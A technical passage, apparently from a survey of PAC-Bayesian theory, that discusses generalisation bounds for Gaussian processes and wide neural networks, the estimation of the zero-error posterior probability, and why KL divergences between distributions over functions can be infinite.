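Seeger tested his theorem on classification, telling handwritten 2s from 3s in MNIST images reduced to 8 by 8 pixels. The exact posterior isn't Gaussian for class labels, so he used two Gaussian approximations, and the reduction to finite Gaussians is exact for both. The Laplace method centres a Gaussian on the most probable function values. The sparse method keeps a tenth of the training examples as an active set, choosing most of them one at a time by a heuristic score. Seeger selected the kernel settings on separate samples of digits, so his bounds needed no grid penalty.

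The table shows averages over ten repetitions, in per cent, for the Gibbs predictor, with δ = 0.01 and 1,000 test images.

| Method | Training examples | Training error | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 500 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 18.2 |
| Laplace | 1,000 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 13.1 |
| Laplace | 2,000 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 10.9 |
| Laplace | 5,000 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 7.6 |
| Laplace | 9,000 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 7.1 |
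| Sparse | 5,000 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| Sparse | 9,000 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 5.0 |

The bounds are three to five times the test error, and they predate Dziugaite and Roy's calculation by 15 years. Calculated from the averages for the Laplace method, the KL divergence was about 40 nats with 500 examples and about 150 with 5,000, so it fell from 0.08 to 0.03 nats per example.

The sparse method was also much faster, taking 16 minutes for the whole experiment with 5,000 examples, compared with 762 minutes for the Laplace method. The sparse method's bound was lower too, which shows that a faster approximation to the Bayesian posterior can have the better guarantee.

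In practice one would use the sign of the posterior mean, which in the sparse case had a test error of 0.84 per cent with 5,000 examples and 0.42 per cent with 9,000. The guarantee for this predictor is twice the Gibbs bound, or 13.4 per cent with 5,000 examples. This is loose, but Seeger's compression bound for the same sparse method was higher, at 30.5 per cent with 5,000 examples. The compression bound relies on the active set alone being enough to reconstruct the classifier.

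### Training a GP on its own bound

Standard GP regression chooses the kernel settings and v by maximising the marginal likelihood. Reeb and colleagues instead minimise the binary-kl bound p, with the grid penalty included:

kl( r(Q) ‖ p ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(number of kernel candidates) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

Since squared error has no upper limit, the bound uses a loss that is 0 if the prediction lies within ε of the label and 1 otherwise. The analyst must either fix ε before seeing the data or add ln E to the KL term to choose among E values. At each training input, a GP's prediction is a single normal variable, so the average loss under Q can be computed from the normal distribution function, without the sampling that neural networks need.

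Finding p takes a numerical search, but Reeb and colleagues showed that its gradient is simple. If b is the right-hand side of the inequality and q the training error, differentiating kl(q‖p) = b gives

dp/db = 1 / [ (1 − q)/(1 − p) − q/p ].

At a training error of 0.02 and a bound of 0.134, the slope is 1.02, so removing 0.01 nats per example lowers the bound by about 0.01.

Reeb and colleagues first tested bound training on the Boston housing data, which has 506 examples and 13 features. They scaled the labels to unit variance, trained on 80 per cent of the data and repeated this ten times. At ε = 0.6, bound training gave a bound of 33 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for a standard GP. At ε = 1, the bounds were 20 and 38 per cent. The improvement came from a smaller KL divergence, which at ε = 0.6 was 0.10 nats per example after bound training and 0.41 for the standard GP. The learned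 noise variance was 0.42 with bound training and 0.066 for the standard GP.

Reeb and colleagues compared bound training with two established sparse methods on three larger datasets, pol (15,000 examples), sarcos (48,933) and kin40k (40,000). VFE, which Michalis Titsias introduced in 2009, keeps Q close to the exact posterior. FITC, which Edward Snelson and Zoubin Ghahramani introduced in 2005, maximises the marginal likelihood of an approximate model. The figures below are for 500 inducing points, ε = 0.6 and a separate length scale for each feature. The test error is the share of Gibbs predictions outside the band, and the squared error is that of the posterior mean.

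| Dataset | Training method | Bound | Test error | Squared error | KL per example (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pol | Bound | 0.083 | 0.015 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| pol | VFE | 0.198 | 0.006 | 0.015 | 0.190 |
| pol | FITC | 0.247 | 0.032 | 0.027 | 0.168 |
| sarcos | Bound | 0.031 | 0.007 | 0.029 | 0.012 |
| sarcos | VFE | 0.092 | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.084 |
| sarcos | FITC | 0.115 | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.079 |
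| kin40k | Bound | 0.115 | 0.034 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| kin40k | VFE | 0.212 | 0.011 | 0.024 | 0.202 |
| kin40k | FITC | 0.277 | 0.048 | 0.053 | 0.179 |

Bound training gave a bound 1.8 to 3.0 times smaller than VFE did, but VFE predicted better on all three datasets. VFE's squared error was about half that of bound training, and its test error was less than half. FITC had a larger test error than bound training on all three datasets, but a lower squared error on two of them.

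When the number of inducing points increased from 100 to 500, the KL divergence of VFE and FITC grew substantially. With the same increase, bound training gave a better bound on kin40k and one that was no worse on the other two datasets.

Reeb and colleagues attribute the higher error to underfitting. A large v reduces the KL term by keeping the posterior close to the prior. The loss could also be responsible, since it ignores all differences inside the band. To test this, they switched to a smooth loss that behaves like squared error for small deviations. The squared error fell by 25 per cent on pol, hardly changed on sarcos and rose by 12 per cent on kin40k, so the loss explains at most part of the higher error.

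A plain test set gives a tighter guarantee here too. On pol, VFE's test error of 0.6 per cent on 3,000 held-out examples would give an upper bound of about 1.1 per cent on the error rate at the same δ, compared with 8.3 per cent for bound training.

The KL term is more clearly useful as protection against overfitting. Reeb and colleagues ran each method from 100 different initial settings on a one-dimensional dataset of 100 points on which FITC is known to overfit. The FITC solution with the best objective value had a noise variance of about 10⁻⁶, so it treated the labels as almost noiseless. Training on the bound gave a noise variance of 0.021. Shrinking the noise variance to zero can't improve the bound, because the log-determinant term in the KL divergence then grows without limit.

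### Later bounds and the log-determinant term

*PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Deep Gaussian Processes* (Föll and Steinwart, 2019) later extended the theory to stacks of GPs in which the output of one is the input of the next, and Chugg and colleagues extended Seeger's theorem to hold at all sample sizes at once.

Flynn asks how fast the error of GP regression falls as n grows, a different question from how small a certificate can be. In his setting the inputs are fixed and the aim is to recover the true function's values at those inputs from noisy labels. The risk is the mean squared distance from the true values. A standard PAC-Bayesian argument bounds it by a quantity of order

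( information gain + (squared norm of the true function)/α ) / n,

where α scales the prior variance. The information gain can grow faster than the effective dimension by a factor of ln n, so this bound falls slightly more slowly than the best possible rate.

Flynn removes the extra factor by replacing the prior P with a posterior computed from the same labels but with a larger assumed noise variance. The log-determinant term then becomes the difference between two information gains, which he calls the relative information gain. A pattern whose prior variance is a million times the noise variance adds 6.9 nats to the ordinary information gain. If the new prior assumes four times as much noise, the same pattern adds only ½ ln 4 = 0.69 nats to the relative information gain, and no pattern can add more.

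The theorem normally does not hold for a prior that depends on the labels. Flynn therefore starts with a prior that depends on the true function, using a technique Catoni developed for priors based on the true risk. He then shows that, with high probability, replacing this prior with the label-dependent one changes the bound only slightly, adding a second ln(1/δ) term.

The resulting rates are minimax-optimal, meaning that no method can guarantee a faster rate for all functions of the same kind. If the kernel's eigenvalues fall like 1/i², for example, the error falls like n^(−2/3), so eight times as much data cuts it to a quarter. The bound contains the norm of the true function, which is unknown in practice, so it explains how fast the error falls but doesn't give a numerical certificate like those of Seeger and of Reeb and colleagues. Flynn leaves random inputs and sparse GPs to future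 work.

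## Classification, and neural networks treated as Gaussian processes

In GP regression the KL divergence has a closed form because the posterior is a Gaussian process. In binary classification, a function f predicts the label 1 where f(x) is positive and −1 elsewhere, and the exact posterior is no longer Gaussian. Its KL divergence from the prior is a single logarithm, but it contains a probability that nobody can compute exactly for a large dataset.

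### The cost of fitting every label

Let C be the set of functions that give every training example its correct label, and P(C) the prior probability of that set. The zero-error posterior is the prior restricted to C:

Q(f) = P(f)/P(C) if f is in C, and 0 otherwise.

Bayes' rule gives this posterior when the likelihood is 1 for a function that fits all the labels and 0 for any other, so P(C) is a marginal likelihood. It is also the limit of the Gibbs posterior as λ grows without end. Every function in C has the same density ratio, Q(f)/P(f) = 1/P(C), so the average of its logarithm is

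KL(Q‖P) = ln 1/P(C).

Any other posterior Q′ that makes no training mistakes has a KL divergence of KL(Q′‖Q) + ln 1/P(C), which is larger. Since the training error is 0, the binary-kl form becomes

R(Q) ≤ 1 − exp( −( ln 1/P(C) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n ).

Suppose P(C) = e⁻³⁰⁰⁰, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. The KL divergence is 3,000 nats and the logarithmic term is 8.3, so the exponent is −0.301 and the error rate is at most 0.26. Although e⁻³⁰⁰⁰ is tiny, it is far larger than the e⁻⁶⁹³¹ that a uniform prior over all 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ labellings of the examples would give. The bound for that prior would be 0.50, the same as guessing.

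Because the density ratio is the same throughout C, the guarantee extends cheaply from the average draw to a single one. A function with error rate above 0.26 fits 10,000 independent examples with probability at most 0.74¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or e⁻³⁰¹¹. By Markov's inequality, with probability 0.95 all such functions in C together have a prior probability of at most e⁻³⁰⁰⁸. Dividing by P(C) leaves them less than 0.04 per cent of the posterior. This argument needs the threshold 0.26 in advance. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove a version without that condition, in which the error of one draw satisfies

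−ln(1 − R(f)) < ( ln 1/P(C) + ln n + ln 1/δ + ln 1/γ ) / (n − 1)

with probability at least 1 − γ over the draw. With γ = 0.05 the example still gives 0.26.

The same paper shows how the KL term relates to the learning curve. P(C) is a product with one factor for each training example, the probability that a posterior fitted to the earlier examples labels that example correctly. If eᵢ is the probability of a mistake at step i, then ln 1/P(C) is the sum of ln 1/(1 − eᵢ), which is close to the sum of the eᵢ when they are small. The KL divergence per example is therefore roughly the average error rate over all of training, including the early steps when the posterior was fitted to few examples. If the error falls like n^(−α), with α between 0 and 1, the bound settles at about 1/(1 − α) times the true error, or twice the error for α = 0.5, provided that the error doesn't vary too much between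 inputs.

### One orthant in n dimensions

A Gaussian process fits the training labels when its values at the n training inputs all have the right signs. The vectors with a given pattern of signs form an orthant, the n-dimensional counterpart of a quadrant. P(C) is the probability that a Gaussian vector with covariance matrix K lands in the one orthant, out of 2ⁿ, whose signs match the labels.

If the function values at two inputs each have prior variance 1 and their correlation is ρ, the probability that both are positive is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). For ρ = 0.9 this is 0.428, and the probability of a positive value followed by a negative one is 0.072. For more than three inputs, there is no closed form for a general covariance matrix. Sampling from the prior is also impractical, because if the probability of drawing a function that fits is P(C) = e⁻³⁰⁰⁰, it would take about e³⁰⁰⁰ draws to get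 one.

Jeremy Bernstein gives an upper limit that a computer can evaluate in *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons*. He keeps the same orthant but replaces the Gaussian over the training outputs with a spherical one, in which the outputs are independent and all have variance s = det(K)^(1/n). The KL divergence of this spherical posterior from the prior is

A = n(ln 2 − ½) + s [ (½ − 1/π) tr K⁻¹ + (1/π) yᵀK⁻¹y ],

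where y is the column of labels. The spherical posterior makes no training mistakes, so its KL divergence can't be smaller than ln 1/P(C), and A is a rigorous upper limit. It also certifies the spherical posterior itself, which is much easier to sample.

If K is the identity matrix, A is exact. For the two inputs with ρ = 0.9, the exact KL divergence is 0.85 nats and A is 1.37 when the labels agree, and they are 2.63 and 3.99 when the labels differ. The limit gets worse as the eigenvalues of K spread out, because s tr K⁻¹ is n times the ratio of their geometric mean to their harmonic mean. If half the eigenvalues are 1 and half are 0.01, A is at least 1.11 nats per example whatever the labels are. The bound on the error rate is then at least 0.67, which is worse than guessing. Kernels that treat similar inputs as strongly correlated often have eigenvalues that are more spread out than this.

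### Estimating P(C)

Most work on networks estimates P(C) instead of bounding it. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, compared the Laplace method that Seeger used with expectation propagation (EP), which replaces the yes-or-no condition on each label with a Gaussian factor and adjusts the factors in turn until they stop changing. On 1,000 inputs the two estimates of ln P(C) differed by less than about 10 per cent, though both could still be wrong. In the example with 3,000 nats, a 10 per cent error would put the bound anywhere between 0.24 and 0.28.

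An estimate of P(C) that is too high can make the certificate false, while one that is too low only loosens it. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compared EP with direct sampling on Boolean functions small enough to allow it, and found that EP tended to underestimate probabilities, especially for complicated functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues had thought that EP overestimates them. The 2020 paper describes the error as a power law, which means that the error in ln P(C) grows in proportion to ln P(C) and doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. The direction of the error is reassuring, but nobody has proved a limit on its size at 10,000 inputs, so the resulting numbers are estimates of a bound.

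### Why very wide random networks are Gaussian processes

Radford Neal showed in 1994 that a neural network with one hidden layer and random weights approaches a Gaussian process as the layer widens. The network's output is a weighted sum of the outputs of its H hidden units. All the weights are drawn independently, and the output weights have variance proportional to 1/H. For any finite set of inputs, each hidden unit's contributions to the output form a random vector. These H vectors are independent and have the same distribution, so by the central limit theorem their sum is close to jointly Gaussian when H is large.

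The kernel is the average, over random weights, of the product of a hidden unit's values at two inputs, multiplied by the variance scale of the output weights. For ReLU units and two inputs of length 1 at an angle θ, this average is proportional to

sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ.

The outputs at two inputs 60 degrees apart have a correlation of 0.61, and at right angles the correlation is still 0.32. For deeper networks, the same argument applies layer by layer, and later authors extended it to convolutional and residual networks.

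Real networks have finite width, so Valle Pérez and colleagues checked the approximation on ten MNIST images. They drew ten million random weight vectors for a network with two hidden layers of 784 units and counted how often each pattern of ten labels occurred. The frequencies agreed closely with those of the corresponding Gaussian process.

They also studied which kinds of function such a prior favours, using a small network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. There are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, so a uniform prior would give each a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. In up to ten billion random draws, a few functions appeared repeatedly, and the curve fitted to the frequencies gives the most common one a probability of about 1 per cent. The common functions were simple, in the sense that a standard compression algorithm greatly shortens their tables of outputs. If real labels also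 follow simple rules, the prior can give them a much higher probability than a uniform prior would, making P(C) much larger than 2⁻ⁿ.

### Bounds on image datasets

Valle Pérez and colleagues combined these ideas and applied them to networks trained to zero training error on 10,000 images. They turned each dataset into a two-class problem, with the first five classes in one group and the rest in the other, and estimated P(C) with EP.

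| Dataset | Convolutional: test error | Convolutional: bound | Fully connected: test error | Fully connected: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.023 | 0.134 | 0.031 | 0.169 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.071 | 0.175 | 0.070 | 0.188 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.320 | 0.485 | 0.341 | 0.518 |

The MNIST bound for the convolutional network corresponds to a KL divergence of about 1,400 nats. The CIFAR-10 bound for the fully connected network corresponds to about 7,300 nats. Coin tosses would give 6,931 nats, so by this estimate the random network was less likely than coin tosses to produce the correct labels. The bounds rise with the true errors and are closest to them, in relative terms, on the hardest dataset. This fits the learning-curve argument, because errors on hard datasets fall slowly, which makes α small and 1/(1 − α) close to 1.

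When the experimenters replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones, the test errors and the bounds rose together. Part of that rise is unavoidable for a posterior that has to fit every label. If 20 per cent of the labels are chosen by coin toss, about 10 per cent are wrong, and no prior can bring the average of ln 1/P(C) below 0.325 nats per example. The bound therefore can't fall much below 0.28, although a perfect classifier would disagree with only 10 per cent of such labels. A Gibbs posterior with a finite λ isn't subject to this limit, because it may leave some training mistakes.

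The results depend on the variance of the random weights. With a standard deviation setting of 1 instead of 10, the fully connected network had a higher bound on MNIST than on the clothing images, which is the wrong order. A union bound over 100 settings would add only 4.6 nats, so the bound can account for the choice of setting with little loss. The choice is harder to justify as a description of training. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the variance of the weights after training and found that it was ten times smaller. When they used that value, every bound exceeded 0.5.

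### The comparison with other bounds

Two years later, Valle-Pérez and Louis set out seven requirements for a bound. It should change correctly with the difficulty of the data, the size of the training set, the architecture and the optimiser, and be close to the true error, quick to compute and rigorous. They judged rival bounds from published results, without rerunning them. On that evidence, the norm and margin bounds for deep networks were all vacuous, and several increased with the size of the training set. Bounds from the neural tangent kernel, which describes gradient descent on infinitely wide networks, were close to 1 once more than 20 per cent of the labels were random. Most stability bounds, which rely on a learner changing little when one example changes, grew with training time, although longer training usually helps.

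They tested their own bound in over 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures on five image datasets. The bound followed the slope of the learning curves, which depended mainly on the dataset. For a convolutional network, it also ranked average pooling ahead of maximum pooling, and both ahead of no pooling, in agreement with the test errors. Pooling merges neighbouring values in an image. The comparison with other bounds is uneven, because they designed experiments around the requirements only for their own bound. But few of the other bounds had any published evidence of following learning curves or architectures so closely.

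The bound doesn't depend on the optimiser, and it can't reflect the network's width because the Gaussian process describes a network of infinite width. Computing it takes time proportional to n³ for n training examples, which limits it to roughly 100,000 examples. It also applies only to two-class problems.

Valle-Pérez and Louis credit much of the bound's tightness to working with functions instead of weights. A Gaussian posterior centred on one trained network leaves out the other weight vectors that give the same function. Reordering the units of a hidden layer, for example, changes the weights but not the function. With 1,000 units there are 1,000! orderings, and if the prior is unchanged by reordering, spreading the posterior Q evenly over all of them lowers the KL divergence by up to ln 1,000!, or about 5,900 nats. The reduction is smaller if the Gaussians for different orderings overlap.

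### Whether training samples from this posterior

The theorem covers functions drawn from the zero-error posterior, whereas practitioners use the function that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) returns. Mingard and colleagues compared the two. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units a million times on the same 10,000 MNIST images, each time from new random weights, and recorded its labels on 100 test images. They also drew a million samples from the matching Gaussian process posterior. Out of about 10³⁰ possible labellings, a few tens made up 90 per cent of the probability under both procedures, and each one's probabilities under the two usually agreed within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the Gaussian process.

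The agreement weakens when the prior is less useful. With 20 per cent of the training labels randomised, and 50 test images, the average error was 13.4 per cent for the trained networks and 5.8 per cent for the Gaussian process. Labellings that both procedures found made up 99.3 per cent of the Gaussian process's probability but only 24.3 per cent of the trained networks'. Raising the batch size from 32 to 512 under Adam also raised the average MNIST error from 1.13 to 2.67 per cent, although P(C) does not depend on batch size.

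SGD need not sample exactly from the posterior. If training gives no set of functions more than c times its posterior probability, the single-draw theorem still covers the trained network, with ln c nats added to the bound's complexity term. In the example with P(C) = e⁻³⁰⁰⁰, even c = e⁵⁰⁰ would raise the bound only from 0.26 to 0.30. However, the experiments compare labels on at most 100 images, and a modest mismatch there could multiply with every further input. Nobody has measured c for whole functions, so applying the bound to SGD relies on correlation rather than proof.

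### Finite networks and learned features

In the infinitely wide limit, the architecture and the weight variances fix the kernel before any data arrive. The posterior can combine the kernel's similarities between inputs in new ways but can't change them. A finite network also adjusts its hidden layers, so its representations of two cat pictures may become more alike as it trains. Researchers call this feature learning. One sign of its value is a 2019 result by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues. Using the neural tangent kernel, which is also fixed in advance, they classified 77 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, about 6 percentage points fewer than the corresponding finite network.

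This objection applies to the estimate of P(C), not to the theorem. A finite network with random weights also defines a prior over functions, and its zero-error posterior includes whatever features help to fit the labels. The remaining problem is to compute its P(C). The sampling methods used by Ujváry and colleagues in 2023 and by Maurer and colleagues in 2025 offer one way to do this, because they estimate the area under the curve of training loss against λ. As λ tends to infinity, that area becomes exactly ln 1/P(C), without requiring infinite width or EP. These methods replace an uncontrolled approximation to an integral with uncertainty about whether a Markov chain has reached its target distribution, and so far they have been used only on small networks.

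## When the KL divergence between random functions is infinite

At any hundred inputs, a wide network with random weights gives nearly the same distribution of outputs as the matching Gaussian process, but the KL divergence between the two distributions over functions is infinite at every finite width. Many other pairs of distributions over functions that look almost alike also have infinite KL divergence. A PAC-Bayesian bound with an infinite KL term is vacuous however many examples the learner has.

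### The supremum over finite sets of inputs

A function on a continuous input space has infinitely many values, so distributions over functions have no ordinary densities to divide. Shengyang Sun and colleagues proved in 2018 that one can still define the KL divergence through finite sets of inputs. Let Q_X and P_X be the distributions of the function's values at the inputs in a finite set X. Then

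KL(Q‖P) = sup KL(Q_X‖P_X), over all finite sets X,

where sup, the supremum, is the smallest number that none of the values exceeds. Adding an input to X never lowers the KL divergence, so everything depends on whether the values level off as X grows. For the posterior of GP regression they do, once X contains the training inputs.

Now take two Gaussian processes with mean zero, and let the kernel of Q be 1.1 times the kernel of P. At n distinct inputs the covariance matrices are 1.1K and K. If K is invertible, as it is for the squared exponential kernel, it cancels from the formula for two Gaussians, which leaves

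KL(Q_X‖P_X) = (n/2) × (1.1 − 1 − ln 1.1) ≈ 0.0023 n.

The KL divergence is 23 nats at 10,000 inputs and about 2,300 at a million, and it grows without bound as the number of inputs increases. Computers store inputs with finite precision, so the number of possible inputs is finite, but it is still enormous. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 grey levels, so the KL divergence over all of them is about 10¹⁸⁸⁵ nats.

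This is because more inputs make the two processes easier to tell apart. One can convert a function's values at n inputs into n numbers that are independent standard normals under P. Their mean square is close to 1 if the function came from P and close to 1.1 if it came from Q. At 10,000 inputs, a cut-off of 1.05 misclassifies fewer than one function in a thousand, and with infinitely many inputs the probability of error is zero.

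### Equivalent or mutually singular

Two distributions are equivalent if they give probability zero to exactly the same events. They are mutually singular if some event has probability 1 under one and probability 0 under the other. Many pairs are neither. For example, the zero-error posterior gives probability zero to the set of functions that get a training label wrong, while the prior gives that set positive probability. By the Feldman–Hájek theorem, two Gaussian measures (Gaussian distributions over a space of functions) are always either equivalent, with a finite KL divergence in both directions, or mutually singular, with an infinite one.

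The dividing line is easiest to see when both processes vary independently along the same infinite list of directions. Let aᵢ be the prior variance in direction i, and suppose that Q multiplies this variance by rᵢ and shifts the mean by mᵢ. Then

KL(Q‖P) = ½ Σ [ rᵢ − 1 − ln rᵢ + mᵢ²/aᵢ ],

and the processes are equivalent exactly when the sum of (rᵢ − 1)² and the sum of mᵢ²/aᵢ are both finite. A constant ratio of 1.1 fails the first condition. If rᵢ = 1 + 1/i, the whole infinite list adds up to only 0.29 nats. If rᵢ = 1 + 1/√i, the ratios still tend to 1, but the sum is infinite. A learner therefore can't rescale the kernel in the posterior alone, which is why tuned kernel settings have to go into the prior, by way of a grid.

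The KL divergence is also infinite unless the shift in the mean is smoother than draws from the prior. For a function drawn from the prior, mᵢ²/aᵢ is 1 on average, so shifting the prior by one of its own draws makes the KL divergence infinite. For the squared exponential kernel, the shift must have derivatives of every order. A Q centred on a ReLU network, whose output has kinks, is therefore mutually singular with that prior even if the two have the same covariance.

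### Finite networks

Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020) proved in *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* that the KL divergence between a model with finitely many weights and a non-degenerate Gaussian process is infinite in both directions. A Gaussian process is non-degenerate if there are arbitrarily large sets of inputs at which its covariance matrix has full rank.

The simplest example is the model f(x) = wx, which has a single random weight w. Its outputs at the inputs 1 and 2 are w and 2w, so the pair always lies on one line. A Gaussian process with a full-rank covariance matrix gives every line probability zero, so the KL divergence is infinite at these two inputs, although it can be 0 at one input. In general, a model with k weights can reach only a k-dimensional surface in the (k + 1)-dimensional space of outputs at k + 1 inputs. That surface has zero volume, provided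 that the outputs don't change infinitely fast as the weights change, which holds for ReLU, tanh and sigmoid networks. For the MNIST network with 471,000 weights, 471,001 inputs are enough to make the KL divergence infinite. A wider network needs more inputs, so it can still approach the Gaussian process at any fixed set of inputs.

The distributions over functions defined by two networks can also be mutually singular. This happens, for example, when two ReLU networks have one hidden layer each, with 100 and 101 units, and the distributions over their weights have densities. Along a straight line through the input space, each hidden unit adds one kink to the output, and with probability 1 no two kinks coincide and none vanishes. The first network therefore has exactly 100 kinks and the second has 101, so the KL divergence between the two distributions is infinite. Burt and colleagues conjecture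 that the same holds for most pairs of different architectures.

Replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence doesn't help. The f-divergences, which include KL, average some function of the density ratio, and each takes its largest possible value whenever two distributions are mutually singular. For total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and P give to any event, that value is 1. A training objective with such a term gives every network in the family the same penalty. Finite models can still approximate Gaussian processes well, and Burt and colleagues give random Fourier features as an example. The KL divergence is infinite because of events that no practical set of predictions would reveal.

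### The same architecture on both sides

Suppose that one applies the same transformation to draws from Q and draws from P. By the data processing inequality, the KL divergence between the results is at most the KL divergence between Q and P. With the map from weights to functions as the transformation, this gives

KL between functions ≤ KL between weights,

provided that the prior and the posterior use the same architecture. By the chain rule, the difference is the average KL divergence between weights given the function, which is never negative.

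For example, let f(x) = (a + b)x, with independent standard normal priors on a and b. A posterior with unchanged variances but means of 1 and −1 has a KL divergence of 1 nat over the weights and 0 over functions, because a + b has the same distribution as under the prior. If both means are 1, the KL divergence is 1 nat in both spaces, so measuring it over functions does not reduce it. Burt and colleagues show that the two divergences are always equal when each function comes from only one weight vector, as in linear regression with independent features.

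When Q's covariance is 1.1 times P's, the KL divergence between the random functions is infinite, but the KL divergence between their signs is 0. Multiplying a draw from P by √1.1 gives a draw from Q without changing any signs, so the signs have the same distribution under both. For a classifier that uses only the sign of the function, the PAC-Bayes theorem can use the KL divergence of 0, because the error rate depends only on the predicted labels.

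Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, build a training method on the first inequality. They use one architecture for both distributions, which keeps the KL divergence finite. To estimate the supremum, they replace the network with its linear approximation around the mean weights, which makes the outputs Gaussian. At every training step they draw several random sets of inputs and take the largest KL divergence among them, an estimator they call crude. The inequality covers the networks but not their linear approximations. The approximations have different slopes for the prior and the posterior, so their distributions can be mutually singular once there are more inputs than weights.

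The KL divergence between distributions over weights can be infinite for the same reason. The set of low-rank matrices in Toure and Stephens has zero volume in the space of all matrices, so their posterior would have an infinite KL divergence from an ordinary Gaussian prior on the full matrix. Defining both the prior and the posterior on the two thin factors avoids this.

With a shared architecture, the prior can only be a distribution that random weights produce. An analyst who wants a smooth or periodic prior, which is easy to specify with a kernel, has to keep the Gaussian process and restrict Q instead. Sparse GPs with inducing points do this by keeping the prior's conditional distribution. *Approximating Measures on Function Spaces* (2026) also restricts Q, but to a more general family built from the reference measure so that the divergence stays finite. These restrictions don't change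 the definition of the KL divergence, so the PAC-Bayes theorem applies unchanged.

### Evaluating KL at chosen inputs

Sun and colleagues kept a Gaussian process prior and a neural network posterior, and replaced the supremum with an average over random finite sets of inputs. Each set contains some inputs from the training data and some from a region around it. The average is never larger than the true KL divergence, and it can be finite when the true one is infinite.

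Burt and colleagues measured the effect of this on Bayesian linear regression, where the exact posterior is available. In one test they drew 40 noisy points from a model with 20 features and evaluated the KL term at 10 inputs. If those 10 inputs stay fixed, the KL term penalises changes to the posterior mean only in directions that change the predictions there. At least 10 of the 20 directions have no penalty, so the model fits them by maximum likelihood. Drawing new inputs at every step worked better and came closest to the exact posterior on three real datasets, but it still overfitted. Estimating the KL term from samples as well, as Sun and colleagues have to do for neural networks, gave worse results.

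Measuring the KL divergence only at a finite set of inputs can make a certificate false, which is more serious than some overfitting. Suppose the prior labels every possible input by a fair coin toss, and Q does the same at the training inputs but gives the wrong label everywhere else. At the training inputs the KL divergence is 0 and the empirical risk is 0.5. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the square-root form would then put the error rate at no more than 52 per cent, when it is close to 100. A certificate needs an upper bound on the KL divergence, but a finite set of inputs gives a lower bound. The exception is a source that can produce only inputs from a known list. The KL divergence over that list is then the whole KL divergence, so the factor of 1.1 adds only 23 nats for a list of 10,000.

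### Regularised KL and Wasserstein distance

*Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence* (Cinquin and Bamler, 2024) replaces the KL divergence with a regularised version, which adds the same small variance γ to both Gaussian measures in every direction and then applies the usual formula. The regularised divergence is finite for any two Gaussian measures and tends to the ordinary KL divergence as γ shrinks to zero. Estimating it from M random inputs gives an error of order 1/√M.

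For the two kernels that differ by a factor of 1.1, each direction still adds 0.0023 nats when its prior variance is far above γ. When the prior variance is far below γ, the added noise makes the difference negligible. If the prior variances halve from one direction to the next, starting at one half, the total is about 0.07 nats at γ = 10⁻¹⁰, the value that Cinquin and Bamler use, and 0.15 nats at γ = 10⁻²⁰. The total therefore depends on γ as much as on the two processes. Adding the same noise to both sides can't increase a KL divergence, so the regularised value is again a lower bound and can't replace the KL term in the theorem.

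The regularised KL divergence works well as a training objective. Cinquin and Bamler compared six ways of training Bayesian networks on 11 regression datasets, and theirs ranked best on average for the probability it gave the test data. They also tested it on 20 measurements of ocean currents, using a kernel that reflects the physics of fluids. Their network's log-likelihood was −6.6, compared with −22.7 for the method of Rudner and colleagues, whose prior comes from random weights. An exact Gaussian process with the same kernel did better still, at −0.5, so using a network made the result worse in this test.

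Wild and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far draws from one distribution must move to become draws from the other. The second-order version is the square root of the smallest possible average squared distance moved. For the two kernels, multiplying each function by 1.049 achieves this minimum, so with a prior variance of 1 at every input the distance is 0.049. The distance stays finite for mutually singular processes. Q can be a Gaussian process with a neural network as its mean.

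Replacing the KL divergence with a squared distance loses the connection to Bayes' rule, because training no longer amounts to finding the member of the family closest to the exact posterior. It also makes the balance between the two terms depend on an arbitrary choice of units. Changing the labels from metres to centimetres multiplies the squared distance by 10,000 but leaves differences in log-likelihood unchanged, whereas the KL divergence doesn't depend on the units.

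### PAC-Bayes bounds built on other distances

A different distance needs a different theorem. Amit, Moran and colleagues (2022), in *Integral Probability Metrics PAC-Bayes Bounds*, replace the change-of-measure step in the proof. Their starting point is a uniform convergence bound u, a limit on the generalisation gap of every hypothesis in the class at once, such as a VC bound. With TV(Q, P) for the total variation distance and u computed at a failure probability of δ/2, the result is

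R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √( u² × TV(Q, P) + ln(2n/δ)/(2(n − 1)) ).

Suppose Q samples from the prior with probability 0.99 and otherwise returns a fixed function to which the prior gives probability zero. The KL divergence is infinite, but the total variation distance is 0.01, so the bound is close to a tenth of u. If Q and the prior are mutually singular, the distance is 1 and the bound is u.

The bound can't improve much on u when the prior contains no information about the task. With a loss between 0 and 1, the risks of Q and P differ by at most their total variation distance. If the prior guesses between two labels and Q errs 5 per cent of the time, the distance is at least 0.45 and the bound at least 0.67u. For deep networks, u is usually far above 1. The bound does better on small classes of functions. Roi Livni and Shay Moran showed in 2020 that the KL version can't give a useful guarantee for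 every data source even in one-dimensional linear classification, while this version can, because u is small for linear classifiers.

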